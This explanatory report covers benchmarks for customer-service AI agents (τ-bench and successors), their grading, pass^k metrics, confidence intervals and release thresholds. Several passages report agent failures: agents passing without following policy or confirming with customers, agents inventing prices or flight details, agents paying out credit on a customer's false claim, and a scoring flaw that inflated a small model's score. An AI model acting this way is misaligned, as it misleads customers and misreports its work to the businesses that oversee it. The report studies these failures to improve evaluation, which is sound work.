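# Benchmarks for tool-using AI agents that talk with users, and how to set release thresholds from their results

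## What these benchmarks test and what a release threshold is

In this report, an AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it look things up and change records, as well as write replies. Before a business gives an agent access to real bookings and refunds, somebody has to test it, often in a simulated workplace with an invented database, a set of written rules, and a second language model that plays the customer. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such test cases with one method of scoring. Whoever runs it gets a percentage and has to decide whether it is high enough to release the agent.

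### A customer with a basic economy ticket

*τ-bench*, where tau stands for "tool-agent-user", gives an example from an imaginary airline (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). A customer wants to change her most recent reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The agent looks up the reservation and finds that she bought a basic economy ticket, the cheapest fare, at 18:00 the day before. It is now 15:00, 21 hours later. The airline's rules forbid changing flights on a basic economy ticket but allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking. So the agent refuses the change and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The customer then asks it just to cancel, and it does.

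A competent clerk would find this task easy, but it takes several steps that depend on each other. The customer never mentions her fare class, so the agent has to look it up. To apply the cancellation rule, the agent has to compare the booking time with the current time. The last step changes a record, so an apology would not undo a mistake.

### The parts of the benchmark

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a structure that τ-bench shares with several later benchmarks. The structure consists of a domain, such as an airline, with its tools, database and policy, and a set of test cases for a simulated user to act out.

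The *agent* is a model plus a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model prompts and tools and runs it in a loop. In τ-bench, the basic scaffold puts the airline's rules into the model's standing instructions. At each turn the model either writes to the customer or calls a tool, and the scaffold runs any tool call and returns the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, points out that a test of "an agent" always tests both the model and the scaffold. A score therefore applies to the combination, and a business that puts the same model into a different scaffold has a different agent.

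The *tools* are ordinary functions. Some only read the database, like the one that fetches a reservation. Others write to it, like the one that cancels a reservation, and these are the tools that move money. The agent can look up any number of bookings without doing any damage except making the customer wait.

The *policy document* contains the written rules. The tools enforce a few of them. For example, the agent gets an error message if it tries to charge a card that is missing from the customer's profile. The tools do not enforce the rule about basic economy flights, and the policy document includes a warning about this. If the agent had called the tool for changing flights, the tool would not have checked the fare class. The only safeguard for this rule is a sentence in a long prompt, which the model has to find and obey at the right moment.

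The *simulated user* is a language model with instructions hidden from the agent. In the episode, they cover who the customer is, which flight she wants, what she would accept instead, and that she says little. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. Because the model writes the customer's lines during each run, the wording and the order in which facts come out differ between runs of the same scenario, but the request stays the same.

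That leaves the *answer key* and the *grader*. The answer key is the database as it ought to look when the conversation ends, together with any statements that the agent must have made to the customer, such as the amount of a refund. The grader compares the run with the key. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard page for a later version of the airline test, spells out the procedure. A program carries out the correct tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and checks whether the agent's database is identical to the result. It then searches the agent's messages for each required piece of text. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the score is their product:

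score = (database matches) × (required statements present)

The grader gives no partial credit. The agent can word its replies however it likes and look things up in any order, and the grader checks what happened in the database. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists.

Suppose the answer key for the episode is a database in which this one reservation is cancelled. An agent fails if it changes the flight to San Francisco, if it quotes the rule correctly and apologises but leaves the customer with a ticket she cannot use, or if it announces the cancellation but never calls the tool. But an agent that cancels without first asking the customer for a clear "yes" passes, even though the policy document requires one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a matching database may be necessary but not sufficient for good service.

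The grading works only if each task has exactly one right final state. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each customer's instructions so that the rules and her wishes together allow only one outcome, and they ran trial conversations to find and remove ambiguities. This is difficult because people can disagree about what an agent may offer after refusing a request. For example, the airline's policy lets basic economy passengers pay for a better cabin, and passengers in a better cabin may change their flights. This would not have helped the customer in the episode, since the airline lets nobody change the destination, but it would help someone who only wants to fly two days later. Anthropic reported in the technical documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model found this route in tasks whose grader expected a flat refusal, and so lost marks. That document calls the route a loophole, at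 odds with the apparent intent of the rules, while the company's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls it legitimate. The disagreement between the two documents shows that writing the answer key also requires judgement.

### How this differs from simpler tests

In a one-shot test, the model responds to a prompt and a grader marks the response. One could turn the episode into such a test: "A customer bought a basic economy ticket 21 hours ago. May she change her flight? May she cancel?" A model given the rules might well get both answers right, but the question already separates the relevant facts, the fare class and the booking time, from everything else in the customer's file. In the conversation, the agent must work out which facts to look for. Mistakes also carry forward. If the agent misreads the booking time, it makes the wrong offer, the customer, who doesn't know the rules,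 accepts it, and the agent then writes the mistake into the database.

Tests of function calling come a little closer. They give a model a request and a list of functions, and check whether it makes the right call with the right arguments. Yao and colleagues object that the user in these tests supplies all the necessary information at the start. A correctly formatted call can also be wrong. The forbidden flight change would have had a real reservation number, a real flight and a payment method on file. OpenRouter describes a failed run in which a small model sent arguments that the tool's format accepted but that were "just wrong about the world". Function-calling tests and tests of conversation are no longer clearly separate. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Yao and colleagues listed among the single-step tests, now has a multi-turn part, and *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training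 agents that talk with users, uses it alongside τ-bench.

### Tasks, trials and the pass rate

A *task* is one scenario in a benchmark, consisting of a user's goal, a starting database and an answer key. A *trial* is one run of an agent on one task, from the user's first message to the final grade. Each trial should start from a clean copy of the database so that changes made in one trial, such as cancellations, don't carry over to the next.

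The *pass rate* is the share of trials that succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes the basic economy task in three trials out of four and a task about checked bags in one out of four, its pass rate is 50%, the average of 75% and 25%. An agent that always passes one of the tasks and never the other would also get 50%. These agents are very different for a customer, because only the second gives the same result every time on a given task. τ-bench therefore also reports pass^k, the chance that all k trials of the same task succeed.

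### A pass rate is an estimate

Suppose an agent runs once on each of 50 tasks and passes 40, a pass rate of 80%. On 50 other tasks of the same kind, it might have passed 37 or 43. Agents are deployed to handle tasks beyond those in the benchmark, so the number of interest is how often the agent would succeed over all the tasks of this kind that someone could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a very large, unseen population of questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of analysis, starts from the same idea, that an evaluation is an experiment and its result is a noisy estimate.

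The *standard error* measures how noisy. Roughly, it is the distance by which the estimate would typically miss the true value if one could repeat the whole exercise with fresh tasks. For pass-or-fail scores it takes little arithmetic. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so that the average is 0.8. Passes, which make up 80% of the trials, lie 0.2 above the average, and fails, the other 20%, lie 0.8 below it. The average squared distance is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is the same as 0.8 × 0.2. Averaging over 50 independent tasks divides this by 50, and a square root brings it back to the original scale:

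√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

or about 5.7 percentage points.

A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the estimate and its standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 69% to about 91%. The "95%" means that if many people each drew their own 50 tasks and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This interval is wide enough to include failure rates from about one customer in eleven to almost one in three.

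Adding tasks narrows the range slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving it takes 200 tasks instead of 50. Repeating the same 50 tasks averages out the agent's luck on each one but adds no new tasks, so treating five runs of 50 tasks as 250 independent results gives an interval that is too narrow. The formula is also unreliable when the measured success rate is near 0% or 100%. An agent that passes all 50 tasks gets a standard error of zero, even though an agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass all 50 about one time in thirteen.

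### What a release threshold is

A *release threshold* is the level that a measured quantity must reach before an agent may be deployed. Suppose a manager at the airline sets the threshold at a pass rate of 75%, and the agent from the example scores 80%. Comparing these two numbers combines three largely separate questions: what level the job needs, whether the data show that the agent has reached that level, and whether the test resembles the job.

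The pass rate to require for release depends on the consequences of failure and on how the tasks were chosen, so statistics alone can't determine it. At a success rate of 75%, an airline with 1,000 conversations a day would have 250 failures a day. If the typical failure sends a customer to the queue for a human clerk, the airline loses some time and goodwill. If it is an unauthorised refund, 250 a day is ruinous, and even 5 might be. The pass rate counts either as one failed trial, so a single threshold on it can't reflect how much worse the refund is. Anthropic's guide recommends that a collection of tasks meant to guard abilities an agent already has should pass nearly 100% of the time, while a collection meant to stretch the agent should start with a low pass rate, so a score of 75% would be alarming on the first and encouraging on the second.

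Whether the data show the level is where the standard error comes in. The interval from 69% to 91% includes 75%, and also a good deal below it. With 50 tasks, then, a score of 80% is compatible with an agent that falls short of the manager's own threshold. Had the agent scored the same 80% on 400 tasks, the standard error would be 2 points and the interval would run from about 76% to 84%, all of it above the line. Same score, same threshold, and a different answer. (How to turn this into a formal test, and what to do when the result is unclear, is a matter for release gates.)

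The standard error is silent on whether the test resembles the job, and I suspect this is where a precise-looking number misleads most easily.

A precise-looking number can make this question easy to overlook. Miller's unseen population consists of more tasks like those in the test, written in the same way for the same imaginary airline. Real callers ask for a different mix of things, and they don't arrive with instructions edited to allow only one outcome. Yao and colleagues also simplified the airline's rules and database to keep the tasks consistent. Anthropic's guide lists "false confidence" among the drawbacks of automated tests that don't match real use.

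The basic economy rule, for example, is similar but not identical to the one on American Airlines' *Basic Economy* page. Neither airline normally lets passengers change these tickets. But American lets them change or cancel within 24 hours of buying, provided that they booked at least two days before departure. The imaginary airline allows only cancellation in those 24 hours and has no two-day condition. An agent that had memorized the benchmark's rule would wrongly refuse changes to some of American's customers and wrongly refund others. American would give the agent its own policy document, and a good agent would follow that instead. Testing whether it does requires tasks that use American's rules. Another 5,000 tasks at the imaginary airline would shrink the standard error to almost nothing but wouldn't show whether the agent follows American's policy.

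## τ-bench: an airline and a shop with simulated customers

Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents to other businesses, released τ-bench in June 2024. The basic economy episode comes from the benchmark's invented airline. Its other business is an online shop, where customers cancel orders and return or exchange items. Yao and colleagues picked these two because flights and products are fairly easy to make up, and because common sense supplies much of the policy. In later versions, called τ² and τ³, Sierra added other businesses and corrected many tasks but kept the basic design.

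### A world made of a database and a customer

Formally, each task is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that chooses one action after another without seeing the whole situation. It has a set of states S, actions A, observations O, a transition function T that gives the next state and observation, and a reward function R. Yao and colleagues add a set U of instructions. What is particular to τ-bench is that the states, actions and observations each have a database part and a user part:

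S = S_db ⊗ S_user

A = A_db ∪ A_user

O = O_db ∪ O_user

So a state pairs the contents of the database with the customer's hidden instructions and the conversation so far. An action is either a tool call or a message, and an observation is either a tool's result or the customer's reply. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the database or the instructions directly, so it has to look things up with tools and ask the customer questions.

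A tool call runs a Python function, and the same call on the same database always has the same effect. The simulated customer's replies, which GPT-4 wrote in the original experiments, vary from trial to trial. Yao and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer, so most of the deliberate randomness came from the customer. A trial ends when the customer sends a stop marker, and the agent gets at most 30 actions.

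### Building the two businesses

The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its agent has 15 tools, 7 of which write to the database, and 115 tasks. The airline has 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 US cities. Its agent has 13 tools, 6 of which write to the database, and 50 tasks.

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench in three stages. They first designed the database layout, tools and policy documents by hand, keeping them as simple as they could. GPT-4 then wrote code to generate customers, orders and flights in bulk, and people fixed the bugs. Writing the tasks came last and took the most work. An author drafted a customer's instructions, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on them, read the conversation, and reworded any instructions that the simulated user had interpreted in more than one way. For the shop, the team ran every task more than 40 times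 and checked those the agent rarely or never passed.

A missing payment detail can spoil a task. If the instructions don't specify a payment method, the simulated user may name a credit card in one trial and a gift card in the next. Even if the agent handles both requests correctly, at least one of the final databases won't match the answer key. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, found that this problem remained in some tasks. The customer had several cards and no instruction to prefer one, so the agent passed if it happened to pick the card in the key. Unclear rules cause the same problem, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks with more than one defensible outcome. Yao and colleagues mention a possible bias from tuning the instructions with an agent built on a single model, GPT-4 Turbo. Ambiguities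 that didn't affect that agent could easily have remained.

The tools make some simple checks but leave other work to the agent. In transcripts that OpenRouter published from the later version of the airline, the booking tool rejects payments that don't add up to the ticket price, and the tool for changing passengers rejects a list of the wrong length. But the agent must work out for itself how many bags to charge for when it uses the booking tool. The free allowance depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin, so the agent has to look it up in the policy document and subtract it from the number of bags.

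In the shop, an agent can change or cancel a pending order only once, and return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. If a customer wants to exchange two items and the agent exchanges only one, it can't exchange the second, even after an error message.

### Mei Davis returns a water bottle

One of the shop's tasks depends on this rule. The simulated user plays Mei Davis, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief." She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instructions are to mention the return and the exchange together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save.

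The agent finds her account and her order, and has to realise that it can't do both the return and the exchange. Returning the bottle would save her the $54.04 it cost. To work out what the exchange would save, the agent has to search the product list for the cheapest bed and the cheapest chair and add up the price differences, which come to $41.64. It reports both figures, Mei chooses the return, and the agent calls the return tool with her order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.

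The answer key consists of that one tool call and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64". The score, which Yao and colleagues call a reward, is the product of the database check and the string check. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions $41.64 gets 1 × 0 = 0, and one that quotes both figures and then exchanges the bed and chair gets 0 × 1 = 0.

Searching for strings is a crude way to check what an agent told a customer. In one of OpenRouter's transcripts, an agent correctly downgraded five bookings but said this saved $14,965, when the true figure was $23,553. That agent deserved to fail, but one that gave the saving as "$23,552.50" would fail too, because the key contains "23553". The check can also be too lenient. An agent could wrongly tell Mei that the exchange saves $54.04 and the return $41.64, and it would pass the check because both strings are there.

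### Passing without behaving well

The shop's rules require an agent to ask Mei to confirm before it returns her bottle, but an agent that doesn't ask could still get a reward of 1, as with the airline ticket cancelled without a clear "yes".

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often this happens. They ran agents based on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 then judged from the transcripts whether the agent had obeyed the policy and described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the passing trials had at least one violation, depending on the model and the business. Counting only trials without violations lowered GPT-5's success rate in the shop from 79% to 58%, and Mistral's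 at the airline from 40% to 9%. Mistral often made up prices or flight details.

A model judge makes mistakes, so the researchers read all 131 airline trials that it had marked as passes with violations, and they agreed with it on about 94% of them. This suggests that the judge raises few false alarms, but reading only the flagged trials can't reveal violations that it missed. The bigger problem for setting a threshold is that the count treats every violation alike. An agent loses its pass whether it describes a fee slightly wrongly or takes an action the rules forbid. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk as a next step. Even so, their result makes it hard to read a τ-bench pass rate as the share of customers whom the agent treated correctly.

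### How to compute pass^k and pass@k

Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k trials of the same task succeed, because a customer-service agent usually gets one attempt and nobody tests it before it affects the customer. Software developers often use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, which suits writing code because automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works.

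Suppose an agent runs n times on a task and passes c times. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. The formula for pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only passes. For pass@k, the fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the groups with at least one pass. Nobody can estimate pass^8 from three trials, since k can't be larger than n.

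An agent might try three tasks 8 times each and pass them 8, 4 and 0 times, respectively. For the task it passes 4 times, C(4, 2) = 6 of the C(8, 2) = 28 possible pairs of trials contain two passes. Only 1 of the 70 possible groups of four trials contains four passes.

| Passes in 8 trials | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass@2 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
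| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

As k grows, the middle task drops out of pass^k and counts almost fully towards pass@k. The other two tasks don't move.

Raising each task's observed pass rate to the power k is simpler than using τ-bench's formula with combinations, but the result is too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 20 trials on each of 507 tasks, gives both formulas. If the trials are independent, raising the *true* pass rate to the power k is exactly right, but the observed rate varies by luck. For a task with a true pass rate of one half, squaring a lucky 6 out of 8 overshoots the correct pass^2 of 0.25 by more than squaring an unlucky 2 out of 8 undershoots it. The simpler formula therefore gives about 0.28 on average with 8 trials and 0.26 with 20.

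### Two agents with the same pass rate

Two agents can have the same pass^1 of 0.5 but different pass^4 scores. An erratic agent that has a 50% chance of passing each task on every attempt has a pass^4 of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. A steady agent that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^4 of 0.5. The erratic agent scores higher on pass@4, with about 0.94 compared with 0.5 for the steady agent.

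Real agents can differ in this way too. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, reports eight attempts on each of 25 tasks. In one of its settings, an agent based on a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. An agent based on an Opus model passed 17 tasks at least once and 6 of them all eight times. The Gemini agent therefore scores higher on pass@8 (76% against 68%) but lower on pass^8 (0% against 24%).

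The number of customers an agent will fail is best estimated from pass^1. Pass^4 is not the chance that the next four callers all get what they need, because different callers bring different requests. If each request is a random draw from the benchmark's tasks, the erratic agent and the steady one both have a 0.5⁴ chance of serving four callers in a row, and both will fail about 500 of 1,000 callers.

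The pass^k metric adds information about how the failures are spread across requests. The steady agent fails on particular requests, so the business can find out which ones, send those to a clerk, and let the agent handle the others. It can't do this with the erratic agent, whose failures aren't confined to particular requests. Letting the erratic agent try again would often work, but only if the failed attempt did nothing that has to be undone, such as refunding the wrong card.

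Pass^8 doesn't distinguish an agent that fails a task once in eight trials from one that fails it every time, since both score zero on that task. Like the pass rate, pass^k also doesn't measure how serious a failure is. The trials of a task vary less than real calls because one model plays the same person with the same wishes in each of them. A high pass^8 is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle customers whose requests no task covers.

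### The first results, from 2024

Yao and colleagues tested twelve models. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with a pass rate of 61.2% in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored almost as high at the airline (34.7%) but much lower in the shop (44.2%). GPT-3.5 Turbo, from OpenAI's previous generation, scored 20.0% in the shop and 10.8% at the airline.

GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%, which the paper presents as a sign of how fragile these agents were. The agent was unreliable on most of the tasks, but it passed a core of them nearly every time. Pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.612⁸) if every task had carried the same 61.2% chance of success, and 61.2% if the agent had always passed the same tasks and always failed the rest.

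To see what went wrong, the team ran GPT-4o once on each of the 115 shop tasks and read the 40 failures. They blamed 4 on typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they fixed. The other 36 were the agent's own:

- In about 20, the agent put a wrong detail into a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent failed to find the one lamp in stock that fitted.
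- In 9, it made the wrong kind of decision, usually because it had missed a rule. The premature exchange of a single item is from this group.
- In 7, it did only part of the job. A customer asked for the wrong address to be corrected in all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

More than half of these failures came from the agent's trouble with searching a database and doing arithmetic, and had little to do with the policy document. These proportions may not hold for the airline, where the rules are harder, or for models released two years later.

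### Taking the policy document away

Yao and colleagues also tested how much the agents used the rules by deleting the policy document from the agent's standing instructions and running the tasks again.

| Model | Shop, with → without policy | Airline, with → without policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% → 56.8% | 33.2% → 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% → 14.5% | 10.8% → 9.6% |

(GPT-4o's starting point at the airline is 33.2% here and 35.2% in the paper's main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is small next to the effect.)

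Without the document, GPT-4o lost two thirds of its successes at the airline. An agent can't guess this airline's baggage allowances or its rules on combining gift cards, so GPT-4o must have been getting them from the document. In the shop it lost only 4.4 points, about one standard error for a score on 115 tasks. It could get most of its successes there by using the tools in the obvious way. GPT-3.5 Turbo's airline score barely changed, probably because it couldn't apply the rules even when it had them.

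A business choosing an agent would find it useful to repeat this experiment by running its own tasks with and without the policy document. If the two scores are close, the tasks hardly test whether the agent follows the rules. A company whose policy differs from common sense needs to know that the agent reads it, and a high score in a shop with sensible rules is weak evidence that it will.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

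Scores on both the airline and shop tasks have risen a lot. GPT-5, released in August 2025, passed 82.5% of shop tasks and 58.0% of airline tasks in the τ² version. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of ready-made tests, ran each task once, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. By autumn 2026, good models scored between 80% and 90% in both businesses. *XYEval* (2026), a September study of how agents respond to bad suggestions, reports baseline τ² scores for five models. In October, Yano and colleagues tested eleven models on the English tasks, 50 for the airline and 114 for the shop, with three trials each. *Prefix Executability* (2026) gives the same task counts for the current release, τ³-bench v1.0.1.

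| Source | Tasks and setup | Model | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2024 | original tasks, GPT-4 as customer | GPT-4o | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| Inspect Evals | τ², one trial, GPT-4.1 as customer | GPT-5 | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| *XYEval*, September 2026 | τ² | GPT-5.5 | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| *XYEval*, September 2026 | τ² | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Yano and colleagues, October 2026 | English tasks, three trials | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 84.5% |
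| Yano and colleagues, October 2026 | English tasks, three trials | GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 84.2% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | τ², Gemini 2.5 Flash as customer | GPT-5.1 | 80.0% | – |

The table shows the trend since 2024, but you can't use it to rank the recent models. The standard error of a score near 88% on 50 tasks is over 4 points, so most of the gaps in the airline column could be due to chance. The setups also differ. OpenRouter, for example, runs the test mainly to compare the companies that host a model, and warns that a different simulated user would shift the scores.

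The version of the tasks matters even more. Researchers at Princeton University report results for the original 50 airline tasks and for the 26 without known faults, such as wrong answer keys. The best agent scores 58.8% on all 50 and 83.1% on the 26. The researchers no longer add new models to Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, where the top score is 56%, from single runs of 2025 models on the original tasks. A reader who relied on that leaderboard would badly underestimate current agents.

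The remaining faulty tasks also limit how high scores can go. Yano and colleagues repaired six airline tasks they considered invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of trials on the original English versions of those six, compared with 95.1% on the 41 tasks that needed no repair. For this model, much of the gap between 85% and 100% seems to come from faulty tasks.

Yano and colleagues also found an error in the scoring software that can greatly inflate a score. When an agent sends an empty reply or a badly formatted tool call, the software treats this as a technical problem and retries up to three times. If the problem persists, it leaves the trial out of the average. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its airline trials with empty replies and still scored 93.3%, better than every large model in the comparison. With those trials counted as failures, it scored 28.7%. The strongest models rarely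 send empty replies, and the correction changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only two or three points. Anyone testing a small, cheap model should check how many trials went into the average.

Agents also score lower when customers make misleading suggestions. *XYEval* reran the tasks with such suggestions added. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 fell from 90% to 52% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 86% to 64%. On the shop tasks, where the rules are easier to guess from common sense, they fell by only about 10 points, to 78% and 79%.

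## Later benchmarks: users who act, large document collections, speech and business software

In both of τ-bench's businesses, the customer only talks, and the agent makes all the changes, such as bookings, cancellations and refunds. Sierra's next version, τ²-bench (June 2025), adds a telephone company whose customers have faulty phones and must press the buttons themselves. τ³-bench (March 2026) adds a bank with hundreds of internal documents and a way to run the older tasks as phone calls. Other groups' benchmarks define success differently, which matters as much for a release threshold as the choice of business.

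### Customers with their own tools

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent 13 tools for the telephone company's records and the simulated customer 30 tools for a simulated phone. Half of the customer's tools read information, such as the status bar, and half change a setting. The agent can turn on roaming for the customer's line, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode.

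The formal model is a two-player version of the one behind τ-bench, a *decentralised* partially observable Markov decision process. The agent and the user each have their own actions and observations, and the state has a database for each of them plus the history of the conversation:

S = S_db,agent ⊗ S_db,user ⊗ S_history

In τ-bench, the customer's part of the state holds only her instructions and the conversation. In τ²-bench, it also includes a phone that the agent can't see, and the agent and the customer can each change what the other observes. For example, if the agent turns on roaming, the customer's status bar may show a connection the next time she looks.

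The tools also make the simulated customer more predictable. In the shop, the simulated customer may invent details missing from its instructions. In telecom, when the agent asks about the signal, the simulated customer calls a tool and reports the result. Barres and colleagues found fewer simulator errors in telecom than in the older businesses. But a language model with 30 tools might also repair the phone on its own, and the test would then reveal little about the agent. The designers therefore have the simulated customer use its tools only when the agent asks it to.

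### Building tasks from faults

People wrote the airline and shop tasks by hand. For telecom, a program combines small faults into larger tasks. Each fault comes with three kinds of function:

- An *initialisation function* creates the problem, for example by turning airplane mode on.
- A *solution function* is a tool call that fixes it, here the customer's tool for toggling airplane mode.
- An *assertion function* checks the result, for example that the phone has service.

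Faults that are mutually exclusive or alternatives go into one group, and a task takes at most one fault from each group. Three groups of two faults each would give 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 tasks, because a task can include either fault or neither from each group but must have at least one fault overall. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks from 15 groups. They use 114 of these, chosen to balance the number of faults and the type of complaint (no service, no mobile data, or picture messages that won't send).

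The program can check every task automatically by creating the faults, applying the solutions, and confirming that all the assertions hold at the end and that the problem isn't solved before the last step. Every task therefore has at least one working solution. For the shop tasks, the only way to establish this was to read conversations.

The 114 tasks reuse the same few faults. An agent that can't fix one of them is likely to fail every task that contains it, so the results are less independent than those of 114 separately written tasks. The simple standard error formula assumes independence, so it probably gives too narrow a range.

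### What it costs to work through a customer

GPT-4.1 passed 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks in these experiments, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the four models in telecom, passing 49%. To find out how much of the difficulty came from the customer, Barres and colleagues reran the telecom tasks without one. The agent got a written ticket stating the problem and the criteria for success, and it controlled the phone's tools as well as its own.

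Working alone raised GPT-4.1's pass rate by 18 points and that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, by 25. The paper reasonably attributes the difference to communication and coordination, but the comparison changes several things at once. With a customer, the agent has to find out what is wrong, explain each step, and keep track of what the customer has done. When the agent works alone, the ticket leaves it less to diagnose, and there is no simulated customer to make mistakes (3 of 50 telecom conversations contained one serious enough to prevent success). I would attribute the 18 and 25 points to the whole conversation, and only partly to the agent's skill at giving instructions.

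A third setting keeps the customer but gives the agent the complete list of tool calls that solve the problem. Scores rose again, more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1. Agents that still fail here do so mostly because they don't get the customer through the steps.

Working with a customer accounted for only part of the difficulty of long tasks. When agents worked with a customer, their pass rates fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Agents working alone scored 30 to 40 points higher on short tasks, but less than 20 points higher on long ones.

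Barres and colleagues also gave some simulated customers a personality. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with her phone, and another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. But each task got one personality at random, so the two customers brought different problems. Also, with about 38 tasks per group, the standard error of a score can be as large as 8 points. A cleaner test would give both customers the same tasks.

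Newer models pass nearly all of these tasks. GPT-5 passed 93.9% of them in the Inspect Evals version, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Removing the customer could raise the latter score by at most 0.7 points, so the telecom tasks can no longer be used to measure how much shared control lowers the best agents' scores. A company could still measure this by running the same experiment on its own harder tasks.

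### A bank with 698 documents

In the older domains, the whole policy fits into the agent's prompt. In τ³-bench's banking domain, the rules are spread over 698 short documents, about 195,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) wrote 97 tasks for this domain in *τ-Knowledge*. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents.

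The agent starts with 14 tools and can discover another 51 only by reading the articles that give their names and arguments. An agent that never finds the article on disputing a transaction can't open the dispute. A failed search therefore affects the final database, so the grader doesn't need to inspect the searches.

In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the order of the two requests matters. Many agents handled them in the order the customer mentioned them. In another task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it.

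The simulated customers follow if-then rules at the important moments, and the model playing them improvises the rest. For instance, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, she remembers that one of them was in a jacket pocket. The rules let the task's author ensure that a particular difficulty comes up, whereas a customer who only improvised might never mention the jacket.

Shi and colleagues tried several ways of giving agents access to the documents:

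| What the agent gets | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | about 2%, average over models |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | about 12%, best models |
| Search by keywords or by similarity of meaning | 24.7%, best model (GPT-5.2) |
| A command line for searching the files | 25.5%, best model (GPT-5.2) |
| Only the documents the task requires | 39.7%, best model (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The last row shows results when agents received exactly the right documents, so they had to use the rules but not find them. The best agent still failed three tasks in five, which means perfect search would have left most of the failures in place. Search still mattered, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 15 points lower when it had to find the documents through the command line.

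Scores were even lower when a task had to succeed in all four trials. The best score on this measure, pass^4, was 13.4% (13 of the 97 tasks), from GPT-5.2 with search by meaning. The command-line set-up with the best pass rate scored 9.3% on pass^4. Which of these two search methods is better therefore depends on the metric, although they differ by only four tasks on pass^4.

To find out why agents failed, Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failures and then grouped the explanations. About 23% involved poor searches or unjustified assumptions, such as recommending credit cards to a customer who had asked about referral bonuses on any account. About 4% involved trusting the customer too much. In one such task, the system shows that a dispute is still under review, the customer claims that the bank has approved it, and many agents pay out the credit. Errors like this probably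 matter more to a bank than all the poor credit card recommendations.

### From 25.5% to 51.3%

The best published score on the banking tasks doubled between March and December 2026. Several things besides the models changed in that time.

| Date | Who ran the test | Model | Search tools | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Shi and colleagues, at Sierra | GPT-5.2 | command line | 25.5% |
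| May 2026 | Sierra | GPT-5.5 | keywords, meaning and command line | 37.4% |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.8 Max | keywords and exact text | 51.3% |

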